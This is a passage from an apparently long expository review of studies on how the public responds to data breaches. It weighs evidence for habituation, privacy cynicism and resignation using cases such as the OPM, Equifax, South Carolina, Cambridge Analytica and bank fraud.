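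Bachura, Valecha and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Public Response to Data Breaches*, bought 18,764 tweets that used the hashtag #OPMHack between June 4 and July 31, and used software to count words expressing anxiety, anger and sadness. They adapted the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief (denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance) into four: anxiety, anger, sadness and acceptance. They replaced denial with anxiety because nobody could deny such a widely reported breach, and dropped bargaining because the victims had nothing to bargain with.

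The tweets roughly followed this order. Anxiety was high at first, followed by a long period of anger and then a burst of sadness before activity declined. But Bachura and colleagues judged the fit from a graph of one breach, and the news was changing over the same weeks. People may have grown angry because officials played down earlier warnings, rather than because anger is the stage after anxiety.

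The evidence for fatigue is that people stopped tweeting faster after later news events than after earlier ones. Bachura and colleagues picked out six events that each set off a burst of tweets. After the first four, activity fell by an average of 35 percent the following day. After the last two, on July 9 and 10, it fell by 84 percent. They took this as a sign that acceptance or breach fatigue was "possibly setting in". *Combating data breach fatigue*, Iowa State University's news story about the research, puts fatigue in its headline and begins with consumers who ignore notices about their shopping data. In the paper itself, however, the team treated fatigue as a subject for future research and explained that they did not yet have the data to test it.

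All of these tweets concern one breach, so at most they show interest in that breach fading. *An exploration of public reaction to the OPM data breach notifications*, another paper on the same breach, asks whether people become apathetic "towards that breach" as more information comes out. We could answer that question with this kind of data. The tweets can't show whether the next theft of government files would get a smaller first reaction.

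Even for a single breach, the 84 percent measures how quickly the tweets fell off, not how strongly people reacted. Suppose one event draws 1,000 tweets on the first day and 160 on the next, while another draws 200 and then 130. Tweets fall by 84 percent for the first event and 35 percent for the second, but the first mattered more to people. To see whether interest was fading over time, we would want to compare the initial bursts of tweets after news of similar importance.

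The steep drop after July 10 also has ordinary explanations. The director's resignation ended much of the drama, and the agency had finally admitted how many files were gone. July 10 was also a Friday, and people tweeted less about the breach at weekends. The weekend can't explain the whole drop, because the second event, on June 12, also fell on a Friday, and the average drop for the first four events was only 35 percent. But the end of the story is enough to account for the rest, even if nobody had grown tired of breaches in general.

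The people tweeting were hardly typical of the public either. The tweets came from 8,379 accounts, and the researchers could identify 140 of these as belonging to victims. Victims expressed no more anxiety or anger than the others, but they expressed more sadness (p = 0.042). Because three emotions were tested, one result that close to the usual threshold of 0.05 could easily be chance.

### How many people read about breaches

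Tweets about a breach come only from people who noticed it. To estimate how many people notice breaches at all, *What breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) used the browsing records of 303 volunteers who had let researchers install monitoring software on their home computers. The study searched these records for pages about six big security incidents that became public between 2015 and 2017. Four were breaches of customer data, at the dating site Ashley Madison, Yahoo, the credit bureau Equifax and Uber. The other two were the Panama Papers, a leak from a law firm, and WannaCry, an attack that locked people's computers for ransom.

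Only 48 of the 303 people, or 16 percent, opened a page about any of the six incidents. Most of the likely victims did not read about the breach that affected them. Of 59 people who probably had an Equifax credit report, 15 read about the Equifax breach. Of 48 people who had used a Yahoo password, one read about the Yahoo breach, although it affected every account. The real figures are probably higher, because the volunteers also browsed on phones and other computers. In a follow-up survey, 109 people from the same monitoring project said they did an average of 57 percent of their browsing on the monitored computer. But even if the figures were doubled, most people would not have read about any of the incidents.

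This supports divided attention as an explanation for weak reactions. Most of Yahoo's users apparently never read about the breach, so they could not have weighed it up and decided to stay. However, the researchers counted only the pages that people opened, so they couldn't distinguish people who missed the news from people who saw a headline and scrolled past it because they had got used to breaches.

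The same study contains a small direct test of fatigue, though the researchers did not present it as one. For each person who read about an incident, they counted the steps that followed, such as reading more about it, looking up security advice or trying to freeze a credit file. They then checked whether people who had already read about other incidents on the list took fewer steps. They estimated that these people took slightly more, but the difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.237).

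That result is weak evidence against fatigue. Only 13 people read about more than one incident, so the reader had already read about another incident on the list in just 18 of the 66 cases. Those 13 are also the people least likely to have grown tired of breaches, because anyone who had would have stopped opening the articles and dropped out of the test. A better test would count how many people read about each breach in a series of similar ones, and would include people who read about none of them.

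The kind of data mattered far more. People took an average of 5.35 steps after reading about the Equifax breach, which exposed Social Security numbers, but 0.5 after reading about the Yahoo breach, which exposed passwords. More people read about Equifax than about any other incident on the list (26), even though it was one of the last. After years of news about breaches, people who read about a serious one still responded to it.

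For *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* (2020), the same team examined the passwords that 249 volunteers entered in 2017 and 2018. Of the volunteers, 63 had accounts at one of nine breached websites. Only 21 of them changed their password there after the breach was announced, and only eight did so within three months. Some of the later changes may have been unrelated to the breach. Most of the new passwords were no stronger than the old ones, and people rarely changed identical or similar passwords on other sites.

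This is a low rate, given that changing a password is useful and takes a few minutes. It counts against the idea that people fail to act only because nothing useful can be done. But we don't know how many people changed their passwords after breaches ten years earlier, so the low rate doesn't show a decline.

### Whether the press lost interest

If people don't read about breaches, newspapers may have stopped giving them much space. Schneier thought journalists had lost interest soon after 2005. But the Target breach got months of coverage, which shows that editors would still give space to a big enough case. That would fit habituation, with Target as the stronger stimulus. The coverage could also mean that editors had always judged breaches by their size and never grew tired of them.

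The nearest thing to a count of press coverage comes from January 2010. The Open Security Foundation, a volunteer group that kept a public list of breaches, had noticed that fewer were coming to light. David Shettler's *Where did the breach go?* (2010) compared the group's list with articles in the New York Times and Google News. He suggested several possible explanations, including better security, organisations keeping quiet and a press that now found breaches "passé".

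IAPP's *Breach media reports down* (2010), a summary of the findings, reports a fall from about 1,000 breaches a month in the world's media between 2005 and 2008 to about 500. These can hardly be separate breaches, since the Identity Theft Resource Center counted fewer than 450 in the United States in all of 2007, and are more likely to be articles. If so, coverage of breaches roughly halved.

But there were also fewer recorded breaches to write about. In *Breach reports decline in 2009, but what does it mean?*, Dissent (2009) reported that both of the main American lists were shorter for 2009 than for 2008. Dissent attributed part of the drop to two information sources going offline and was unsure about the rest. The lists may also have depended partly on the press, since a compiler who learns of breaches from newspapers will record fewer when newspapers stop reporting them. So we can't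 simply use the number of articles per listed breach as a measure of interest.

Later studies found coverage rising. Sean Aday of George Washington University said in an interview with the Hewlett Foundation, which had commissioned his research, that stories about cyber issues in major news outlets increased steadily from 2014 to 2017. The most common kind of story reported an event, such as a hack. His count also includes subjects such as Russian interference in the 2016 election, so it doesn't measure coverage of breaches alone. *The efficacy potential of cyber security advice as presented in news articles* (2023), an Oxford study, reports a sharp increase since 2018 in security advice in the news.

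Rising total coverage doesn't settle whether attention faded, because the number of breaches was also rising. If newspapers print 1,000 articles in a year with 100 breaches, and 1,500 articles a few years later in a year with 300, total coverage has risen by half, but the average per breach has fallen from ten articles to five. Even that drop wouldn't necessarily mean attention had faded if most of the extra breaches were too small to make the news in any year.

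A proper test of the claim that press attention faded would count the articles that a fixed set of newspapers ran in the first week after each of several breaches, similar in size and kind but from different years. No such count seems to have been published, so this is the least tested part of breach fatigue, though people still repeat it. *Don't tune out data breach security* (2019), a guide for business reporters, cites security experts who say consumers now tune breaches out as "white noise", but gives no figures on coverage or readers.

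Researchers could probably do better with existing data. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (2022), a study of hiring, used figures on press coverage and online searches for individual breaches. It found that companies under more public scrutiny hired relatively more security staff and relatively fewer lawyers and public relations people. Similar figures over enough years could show whether comparable breaches now get less coverage than they used to.

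## 2016 to 2019: resignation, inevitability and the lack of alternatives

By 2016, plenty of evidence showed that people did little after a breach. Surveys kept suggesting that they cared, although a common explanation for their inaction was that they didn't. Online privacy researchers had found the same puzzle a decade earlier and called it the privacy paradox. Users say they worry about their personal data, but they keep handing it over and take few precautions. The paradox concerns everyday data collection more than breaches, but several current explanations of breach fatigue come from research on it.

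Between 2016 and 2019, several groups of researchers suggested that people who care about their privacy may do nothing to protect it because they are worn out or think it's no use. *Privacy cynicism* (Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini, 2016) reviews three older explanations. Users may decide that a service's benefits outweigh its risks, they may trust the company, or they may not understand the danger. Hoffmann and colleagues doubt that these are enough, because many users know too little to weigh benefits against risks, there is little sign that they trust companies like Facebook or Google, and people who stay worried for years can hardly be unaware of the risk.

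### Tired of warnings

Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, came across one version of this idea by accident. They had interviewed 40 ordinary computer users about what they did online and what they knew about security tools, using questions that did not mention fatigue. When Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and two colleagues reviewed the interviews, they found signs of it in 25 of the 40, according to the Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches* (2016).

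NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* describes security fatigue as a weariness or reluctance to deal with computer security, and attributes it to having to make too many decisions. People who once had one password at work now had 25 or 30, and each warning or update required another decision. When there were too many decisions to manage, they avoided them or took the easiest option.

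One interviewee who admitted to being "desensitized", a word that suggests habituation, was talking about e-mailed virus warnings. The interviews date from 2011, before the large breaches at Target, Home Depot and Yahoo, so those breaches can't have caused the weariness. According to CyberScoop's *NIST study warns on cyber 'security fatigue'*, 40 interviewees can't represent the American population.

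When Yahoo disclosed a breach of more than a billion accounts in December 2016, the Internet Society article nonetheless cited the study to predict that the news would do little to improve ordinary people's security. The prediction may have been right for a simpler reason, since the study of browsing records suggests that most Yahoo users never read about the company's breaches.

Some interviewees were unworried rather than tired. They didn't think anyone would want their data, and one was happy to let thieves read an e-mail about blueberry muffins. Others thought security was their bank's job. NIST also reports that some asked how they could protect their data when large organisations so often fell victim to attacks. Only that complaint connects inaction with breaches, and it is about futility more than fatigue.

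### Exhaustion, cynicism and resignation

*The role of privacy fatigue in online privacy behavior* (Choi, Park and Jung, 2018) draws on burnout research to define privacy fatigue as a combination of emotional exhaustion and cynicism. In its survey of 324 internet users, fatigue had a stronger effect on privacy behaviour than privacy concern did. The survey took place in South Korea, according to *Online Privacy Fatigue* (van der Schyff, Foster and colleagues, 2023), a review of 23 studies. The behaviour measured included what people intended to disclose, which may differ from what they later disclosed.

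Choi and colleagues start from the idea that repeated breaches have given people a sense of futility. Their survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the breaches or the sense of futility came first. *Online Privacy Fatigue* reports that the survey also found no relationship between fatigue and concern. If fatigue were simply a loss of concern, the most fatigued people should have been the least concerned.

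Hoffmann and colleagues define privacy cynicism as a mixture of uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust about how online services handle data that makes protecting oneself seem futile. They describe it as a way of coping with a contradiction, such as mistrusting Facebook but using it every day. Someone who decides that precautions are useless has no reason to feel bad about taking none.

Their evidence comes from Germany in the autumn of 2014. They held 12 focus groups of eight people each in Berlin and Frankfurt, and another 96 people took an active part in ten-day online discussions. One participant had read that hackers had broken into PayPal, and concluded that nobody who used eBay or Amazon had any control over their data. Another thought that hiding one's digital tracks would mean becoming "some kind of dropout living in the mountains".

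Hoffmann and colleagues searched the transcripts for statements that matched elements of cynicism they had found in other research. Their analysis shows how cynical users reason, but not how common they are. They had expected cynicism mainly among people with poor computer skills, yet some skilled users were also cynical because they knew how much work proper protection would take.

Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini later surveyed 1,008 Germans for *Data capitalism and the user* and measured each part of privacy cynicism separately. People who felt more resigned did less to protect themselves, while those who felt more mistrust did more. Powerlessness and uncertainty had no effect. A breach may make people both more mistrustful and more resigned, so it could either increase or reduce how much they protect themselves.

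In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) focus on the feeling of wanting control over personal data but being unable to get it. They consider this "digital resignation" a rational response to surveillance, and they argue that companies encourage it through routine practices, such as using jargon to explain what they do with data. A company that profits from personal data has an interest in users believing that resistance is pointless.

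That argument fits tracking better than breaches, because companies track people deliberately but rarely mean to lose their data. After a breach, though, a company benefits if customers believe that its competitors are just as careless. This is perceived inevitability, the belief that the harm will come whichever company one uses. Vague breach notices may encourage it, and we saw that most American notices in 2025 didn't explain the attack. But companies may keep notices vague because their lawyers fear lawsuits, and Draper and Turow offer a theoretical framework without testing whether vaguer notices make people more resigned. *Data disaffection* (Grover, Widera and Ananny, 2025) extends the theory from individuals to institutions and describes how the data economy cultivates the feeling that data collection is inevitable.

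The table compares these states of mind with habituation. The predictions follow from the definitions, and researchers have not tested all of them on breaches.

| Term | State of mind | Prediction for the next breach |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The news no longer startles people | Concern falls, and action falls with it |
| Security fatigue | Tired of warnings and decisions | People skip anything laborious but accept protection that needs no decisions |
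| Privacy fatigue | Exhausted and cynical | Even worried people make little effort |
| Privacy cynicism | Mistrustful, unsure and convinced that precautions are futile | Concern no longer leads to action, even if the action is cheap |
| Digital resignation | Wanting control but unable to get it | Concern stays high with little action, until people gain some real control |
| Perceived inevitability | Expecting the same harm from every company | Customers stay because competitors look no safer |

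### Equifax and the missing exit

In September 2017 Equifax announced that hackers had taken data including names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. The number of victims eventually reached about 147 million. Equifax is one of the three big American credit bureaus, which collect records of people's debts and payments and sell reports on them to lenders. Most of the victims had never chosen Equifax and had no way to leave, since even someone who closed every credit card would still have a file there.

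Customer churn cannot measure how people reacted to the Equifax breach, because the 147 million victims could not have left the company however angry they were.

People affected by the 2017 Equifax breach could protect themselves by freezing their credit files. A freeze stops most new lenders from seeing the file, which makes it hard for a thief to open an account in the victim's name. People had to request a separate freeze from each of the three bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and then lift the freezes before applying for a loan. Equifax dropped its fee after the breach, but in many states the other two could still charge one. Congress made freezes free nationwide only from September 2018, a year after the breach was announced.

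For *I've Got Nothing to Lose* (2018), Zou, Mhaidli and colleagues interviewed 24 American consumers after the Equifax breach. Many knew about the breach and were concerned, but few knew whether it had affected them, and even fewer had done anything to protect themselves. Neither understanding how credit bureaus worked nor being aware of the risk explained who acted. People were put off by the cost and effort, thought they were unlikely to become victims, or preferred to wait until something bad happened.

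Only part of that is resignation. People who expect to escape harm aren't resigned to it, and people who put off a tedious job may still believe it would work. The interviews support the general point that people who care may do nothing, but with 24 interviews, we can't tell how common each reason was among the 147 million.

Victims got an easier way to respond in July 2019, when Equifax reached a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), other authorities and the victims' lawyers that provided up to $425 million for consumers. Victims could claim free credit monitoring, or up to $125 in cash if they already had monitoring. The fund for cash payments held $31 million, enough to pay the full amount to 248,000 people, or about one victim in 600. So many people applied that the FTC warned within days that they would get far less than $125. By December, victims had filed more than 15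 million claims of various kinds, according to the court that approved the settlement.

That is about one claim for every ten victims, more than two years after the breach. A claim for $125 is weak evidence of concern for privacy, but millions of people evidently remembered the breach, or noticed the news about the money, and were willing to fill in a short form. They also learned that they would get little of the promised money. This could have made them more resigned, although the claims data can't show whether it did.

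### When people do act

A breach five years before Equifax provides better evidence of what people do when help is easy to get. In October 2012 South Carolina's tax agency, the Department of Revenue, announced that a hacker had stolen 3.8 million Social Security numbers and data on 3.3 million bank accounts. The breach affected about 81 percent of the state's residents. As with Equifax, they couldn't take their business elsewhere. But the state offered a free year of credit monitoring and advertised it widely, and the call centre took an estimated 693,000 sign-ups in the first 12 days.

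*How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit* (Mikhed and Vogan, 2017) measured the response to the South Carolina breach using anonymous credit records for 5 percent of Americans who had a credit file. It compared South Carolina with North Carolina and Georgia, where demand for fraud protection had followed a similar trend before the breach. Few people outside South Carolina had lost data, so a sudden difference between the states was probably due to the breach.

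More than 29 percent of South Carolinians with a credit file took up credit monitoring within about eight months. In the quarter of the announcement, the odds of signing up were 48 times higher than in the comparison states. The odds of freezing a file rose 34-fold, although the state had mentioned freezes only in passing. The ratios are so large because hardly anyone used either protection in normal times. If one person in 1,000 would normally freeze a file in a given quarter, multiplying the odds by 34 raises that to only about 33 in 1,000.

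Sign-ups for most kinds of protection returned to normal within about two quarters. Monitoring took slightly longer, probably because the state had extended the sign-up deadline. This decline followed a single breach, and it doesn't mean that people had stopped caring, because a freeze stays in place until the owner lifts it.

Mikhed and Vogan also separated the effect of having one's data stolen from the effect of hearing about a theft. Some people in Georgia and North Carolina saw the same local news as South Carolinians because they shared a television market, but their own data were safe. They barely reacted, even though some of the protection was free for them too. A weak reaction to breach news may therefore mean only that people's own data weren't stolen, and not that they have grown numb.

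The study found no sign that victims switched lenders or stopped using their credit cards. This is weak evidence about fatigue or a lack of alternatives, because the tax agency had lost the data and the banks had done nothing wrong.

The price of freezing a credit file can't fully explain why Equifax's victims didn't act as South Carolina's did, because Equifax also offered a free year of credit monitoring. South Carolina could tell anyone who had filed a tax return since 1998 to sign up, whereas few of the people Zou and colleagues interviewed knew whether Equifax had lost their data. Equifax's victims also had to accept help from the company that had just lost their data, while South Carolina's monitoring came from an outside company. We can't say how much each of these differences mattered, especially as the Equifax evidence comes from a few interviews and the South Carolina evidence from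 millions of credit records.

A survey by the research organisation RAND suggests the same. For *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (2016), Ablon, Heaton and colleagues questioned about 2,000 American adults. Among those who remembered getting a breach notice in the past year, 62 percent accepted an offer of free credit monitoring, but only 11 percent stopped dealing with the company. The 62 percent isn't comparable with South Carolina's 29 percent, because it covers only people who remembered a notice, and anyone who threw the letter away unread probably wouldn't have remembered it.

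The gap between the two RAND figures seems to fit people who care but can't easily leave. However, 77 percent were also highly satisfied with how the company had handled the breach, so many may have stayed simply because they were content, without being resigned or used to breaches.

*Online Privacy Fatigue* reports a survey of 993 Americans by van Ooijen and colleagues. People did more to protect their privacy when it took little effort, but only if they were low in cynicism. If that also holds for breaches, a free one-click credit freeze would help people who are busy or short of money, but not those who have decided that nothing works. The survey was taken at a single time, though, and nearly three in ten people did accept South Carolina's free offer.

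### Watching resignation develop

Most of these studies questioned people only once, so they couldn't show anyone becoming resigned. *From Neglect to Resignation* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. Of the 25 who completed all four interviews, 20 went through the same three stages.

In the first stage, participants let apps use their photos, contacts and location because the apps seemed to need them. Later, they noticed that things they had looked at in one app were advertised in another, and they began taking precautions. Some turned off permissions or stopped liking videos, and one kept deleting and reinstalling an app to disrupt its recommendations. By 2023 most had largely given up. They were more worried than before, especially about AI systems that could infer private facts from scattered data, but they no longer thought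 their precautions made much difference. One participant thought data access was reasonable in 2014, was switching off permissions in 2020, and was doing almost nothing by 2023, explaining that "However you handle your data, it will still be collected."

Five of the 25 did not follow this path. One was never interested in privacy, and another thought the problem hopeless from the start. The other three were still protecting themselves in 2023, although they found it exhausting. One of them had become especially careful after someone used a stolen identity number to take out a mortgage.

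Meng and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and decided themselves which stage each person had reached. They don't claim to have proved what caused the changes. They think conditions in China made people feel more powerless, because a few large apps there combine messaging, payment and proof of identity. Someone who can switch to another app may take longer to become resigned.

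The study is still the best evidence here that resignation can grow over time. Resignation can explain breach fatigue only if it grows, because a constant level would have weakened the reaction to every breach equally. But the participants were responding to tracking, so the study doesn't show that repeated breaches increase resignation.

### What the surveys favour

Habituation and resignation both predict that people will do less after each breach, but only habituation predicts that they will also worry less.

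The surveys fit resignation better than habituation. The Identity Theft Resource Center's 2025 survey found widespread anxiety and a common belief that nothing would help. Meng and colleagues found that people grew more concerned but did less, which is hard to explain by habituation. The Equifax interviews also found more concern than action, though people had several reasons besides hopelessness.

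But like the surveys from 2014, these surveys of breach victims include no earlier figures for comparison, so concern may have fallen too, in which case resignation and habituation would both be partly right. Surveys also tend to ask about general worry, which is easy to express. A person may remain worried about identity theft for decades and still pay less attention to each new headline. Resignation is therefore the better explanation for why many worried people do nothing, but habituation could still explain why they read less about the next breach.

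### Whether breaches cause the resignation

Choi and colleagues assume that repeated breaches make people feel helpless. But when van der Schyff and colleagues searched for studies in June 2022, they found little research on how privacy threats and invasions relate to resignation. No later study seems to have tested the effect of repeated breaches directly.

The German survey by Lutz and colleagues came closest to showing that breaches cause resignation. It found a statistical relationship between people's experience of privacy threats and how resigned they felt. But breaches became common around the same time as people had to manage more passwords and tracking spread across phones, and any of these could make people feel helpless. Resignation may also come before the breaches, if resigned people sign up for more services without much thought and so have more data to lose.

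Individual cases don't settle it either. The German who had only read about a breach at PayPal felt powerless, while the Chinese victim of identity theft, who had suffered serious harm, became more careful. It's possible that a stream of distant breaches makes people give up while a single painful one makes them act, but two people are far too few to establish that.

A better study would survey the same people every year about how worried they are and how much control they think they have, and record which breaches involved their data. If repeated breaches cause resignation, people caught in several should lose their sense of control faster than similar people caught in none, while staying just as worried. If both groups lose it at the same rate, the cause is probably something they share, such as tracking or constant news about other people's breaches.

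## 2018 to 2026: what customers' spending and usage records show

Surveys can show that people are worried or resigned, but not whether they kept shopping. Since 2018, several research groups have published studies based on records of how much customers spent after a breach, how they paid and whether they came back. Most of these studies have a better comparison group than the Home Depot study did, and most show how long the reaction lasted.

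### Small precautions and short absences

*The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) used the records of a retailer that sold through several channels. A breach had exposed only some customers' data, so the researchers could compare how the two groups' spending changed after the announcement. The exposed customers cut their spending by 32 percent, according to *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* (Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues, 2026), which describes the effect as short-lived. Customers also moved from the breached channel to the retailer's other channels, avoiding the channel that seemed dangerous more than the company. The retailer's most loyal customers reacted least.

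The unaffected customers had probably heard about the breach too, so the comparison, like the one at Home Depot, would miss any loss shared by both groups. Schlackl and Pethig (2024), in *Wait, Is This Dangerous For Me?*, point out that breach research generally lacks a group of people who have heard nothing. They created one in a pilot experiment, in which 32 Americans read that their own mobile phone company had suffered a breach and 34 read no news. Those who read about the breach had a slightly worse attitude to the company, but the groups did not differ significantly in trust or in intention to switch. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point on its seven-point scales.

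*Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) examines a breach at the Indian food delivery platform Zomato, where customers could keep ordering and pay in cash. After news of the breach, digital payments immediately fell by 9 percent relative to cash payments, but the gap had disappeared three months later. The numbers of customers joining and leaving changed only slightly and briefly. Breaches at an online grocer and a bank had even weaker effects.

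Fewer than 9 percent of customers may have reacted, because each customer who switches from card to cash both reduces digital payments and increases cash payments. Suppose the platform took 100 payments of each kind. If five customers switched, there would be 95 digital payments and 105 in cash, a 9.5 percent fall in digital payments relative to cash.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that customers value convenience more than they fear payment risks. But the Zomato hackers took e-mail addresses and passwords, not card numbers, so a customer who soon went back to paying by card may have judged the risk correctly.

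Users of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, had much more to fear when hackers stole its data in 2015. All of them were potential victims, so Turjeman and Feinberg (2024), in *When the Data Are Out*, compared them with earlier members at the same stage of membership. For example, they could compare people in their tenth week on the site when the news broke with earlier members in their tenth week, before anyone knew of a breach.

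In the first week after the news, the share of users who deleted photos was about 2.8 percentage points higher than expected. By the second week it was slightly lower than expected. The share who searched for other members barely changed in the first week, then was 3.4 points lower than expected in both the second and third. Messaging was down 1.4, 2.4 and 1.9 points in the three weeks.

The abstract of *When the Data Are Out* mentions "hints" of a return to normal by the third week, but these figures give little support for that except for photos. Even for photos, a return to normal doesn't necessarily mean people became less afraid, since someone who has deleted their photos has none left to delete.

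Dominik Molitor of Fordham University studied a hotel company's total revenue after a breach of more than 380 million customer records, according to the Stevens Institute of Technology's summary of his research. Revenue declined for about two months and then recovered, though the summary doesn't give the amounts. The description fits Marriott, which disclosed a breach affecting 383 million guests in 2018.

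Total revenue reflects losses from non-victims who stayed away because of the news, which the retail study could not measure. However, revenue doesn't show whether the same guests came back or new ones replaced them. Molitor suggests that consumers may pay limited attention to privacy. Guests may also have had loyalty points to use, or an employer that chose the hotel.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

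Spending records can't show whether a customer who returns after two or three months has forgiven the company or is using it reluctantly. Schlackl and colleagues therefore went back to surveys, but with a proper comparison group and the same respondents each time.

Their case was Facebook, where a personality quiz collected data in 2015 from the 270,000 users who took it and, without asking, from their friends. The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used the resulting 87 million records to target political advertising. Facebook's rules at the time let apps take data about users' friends, so nobody had to break in. The incident still counts as a data breach here because those friends had never agreed to let the firm have their data.

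The story became a scandal in March 2018. On April 9 Facebook began telling users whether the quiz had taken their data. Schlackl and colleagues surveyed 380 American users on April 7 and 8, just before they could find out, and again from April 24 to 27. By the second survey, 104 knew their data had been taken and 276 knew it had not.

One of the questions was how far users felt that Facebook had broken its side of an unwritten agreement with them, on a scale from one to seven. Victims' average score rose from 4.64 to 4.76, which looks like hardly any reaction. But the score of non-victims fell from 4.68 to 4.22 over the same weeks, probably because the scandal was leaving the headlines. Without the bad news, victims would presumably have calmed down as well. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first:

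(4.76 − 4.64) − (4.22 − 4.68) = 0.12 + 0.46 = 0.58

Learning that they were victims therefore raised the score by 0.58 points, almost five times as much as the simple before-and-after comparison suggests. The calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Schlackl and colleagues couldn't check this directly because they had only one survey from before the notices. Victims had more Facebook friends, since a single friend taking the quiz was enough to expose them, but the results changed little when the researchers compared users with similar numbers of friends.

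The table shows the changes in all six measures. The last column comes from a third survey in November, which 183 of the 380 completed.

| Measure (seven-point scale) | Change among victims, April | Change among non-victims, April | Difference | Difference after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to keep using Facebook | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.24 | +0.36 |
| Trust in Facebook | −0.22 | +0.01 | −0.23 | +0.11 |
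| Sense of a broken agreement | +0.12 | −0.46 | +0.58 | +0.31 |
| Feelings of violation | −0.01 | −0.42 | +0.41 | +0.10 |
| Sense of belonging on the network | −0.28 | +0.08 | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| Anxiety about using the network | +0.25 | +0.09 | +0.16 | −0.08 |

In April the differences were small, though statistically significant for everything except anxiety. The fall in people's intention to keep using Facebook disappeared when Schlackl and colleagues counted only the 77 victims whose friends had exposed them, leaving out the 27 who had logged into the quiz themselves.

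None of the six differences between victims and others was significant in November. The gap had clearly closed for trust and belonging. The evidence is weaker for the sense of a broken agreement, because more than half of the original difference remained and only 52 victims answered the third survey. The 95 percent confidence interval for that measure runs from about −0.16 to +0.78, so the feeling may have vanished or not faded at all.

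Even where the gap closed, victims may not have regained the trust they had before the scandal. The first survey took place three weeks after the story broke, so everyone in it could already have read about Cambridge Analytica. If all Facebook users lost trust in March and never recovered it, victims and non-victims would still end up with similar scores. The study measures the extra effect of learning that one's own data was involved, which mostly faded within six months.

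### Whether dependence explains the recovery

In a summary titled *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches*, Sabherwal (2026), one of the study's four authors, warns companies not to mistake the recovery for restored confidence. He thinks switching costs, dependence on the platform and inertia play a central part in the recovery. Facebook users, for example, can't easily leave if their friends stay.

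The psychological theory of cognitive dissonance could explain why attitudes recovered. People feel uncomfortable when they dislike something but keep using it. A user who can't leave Facebook can reduce that discomfort by deciding that the breach wasn't so bad. If this explanation is right, attitudes should soften most over time among the people who depend most on the platform.

Schlackl and colleagues tested this with an invented social network, SocialNet. They told some of the 653 participants that most of their friends used only SocialNet and that they had posted a lot there. They told the others that their friends were spread over several networks and that they had posted little. Everyone then read a breach notice and answered questions about SocialNet. Three or ten days later, participants read that a week or six months had passed since the breach and answered the same questions again.

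The participants who were locked in reacted more mildly from the start. Their intention to keep using SocialNet was 1.21 points higher than that of the participants who were free to leave, and their trust was 0.45 points higher. They also felt more conflict and discomfort, as the theory predicts. But their feelings of violation did not fade between the two surveys. Among the participants who were free to leave, feelings of violation fell by 0.25 points and the intention to stay rose by 0.22.

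The experiment therefore only partly supports the idea that dependence explains the recovery. It suggests that people who are locked in judge a company less harshly straight away and keep using it while still uneasy. It doesn't suggest that being locked in makes bad feelings fade, because they faded among the people who could leave. Schlackl and colleagues think people who can leave may notice that they are still using the network and conclude that the breach can't have bothered them much. They accept that they can't prove this without observing behaviour. The network in the experiment was fictional, so participants couldn't have noticed themselves still using it.

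The first result also has a simpler explanation. The locked-in group may have liked SocialNet better even before reading the breach notice, because a network is more attractive when all your friends use it. The researchers asked about SocialNet only after participants had read the notice, so they had no earlier answers to compare.

The real Facebook users don't clearly fit the theory either. Relative to non-victims, trust fell by 0.30 points among victims who spent more time on Facebook and by 0.16 points among those who spent less. The estimates are too imprecise to show that heavy users reacted more strongly, but there is no sign that dependence softened the first reaction.

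### Customers who did leave

Switching costs don't always keep customers loyal after a security failure. Moving every account and direct debit to another bank is tedious, yet some customers do it after fraud. *Security, Fraudulent transactions and Customer Loyalty* (Somanchi and Telang, 2016) uses up to five years of records on about 500,000 customers of a large American bank. Nearly 20,000 of them had reported payments they had not authorised. The researchers matched each victim with three customers who had similar balances and habits but no fraud.

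Victims were 3 percentage points more likely to close all their accounts within six months, even though the bank refunded the money within ten days. The effect was much smaller when the bank could trace the payment to a known source.

Somanchi and Telang later expanded the study with Vamsi Kanuri of the University of Notre Dame. Roddel (2025) reports in *Banks that identify fraudsters increase loyalty, retain more defrauded customers than others* that when the bank couldn't identify the fraudster, victims were 40 percent more likely to leave than customers who had never suffered fraud. When it could, they were 62 percent less likely to leave. Kanuri says in *Customers can become more loyal if their banks solve fraud cases* that the bank identified the fraudster in only about 13 percent of cases. Together, these figures imply that victims overall were about 27 percent more likely to leave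 than customers who had never suffered fraud.

The benefit of catching the fraudster may be smaller than it appears, because the payments with a known source in the 2016 version included merchants' mistakes and charges by someone in the customer's own household. Those are less alarming than theft by a stranger, so customers might have stayed however well the bank investigated. Long-standing customers were also more likely to leave in the first version, whereas new customers were more likely to leave in the second.

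Kanuri leaves open whether customers would respond to a data breach in the same way. Fraud victims see money disappear from their accounts, while most breach victims see no loss. The strong reaction to fraud fits the idea that people have learned to ignore breaches because breaches seldom do visible harm. Some of that reaction may also fall on the wrong company. If a shop leaks a card number and a thief uses it months later, the customer may never connect the two and may leave the bank instead of the shop.

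Hospital patients seem to have reacted to a breach itself, and for longer than any of the shoppers did. Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers* describes research by Ke, Wang and Foutz on a breach at University of Washington Medicine, a hospital group in Seattle. They used a year of location records covering a quarter of the city's population. After the breach, 77 percent of the consumers they studied cut their visits by 18 percent, and the effect was still there ten months later. About 9 percent switched to another provider, and another 9 percent stopped seeking this kind of care. The effect was stronger for people who needed more care or had fewer alternatives.

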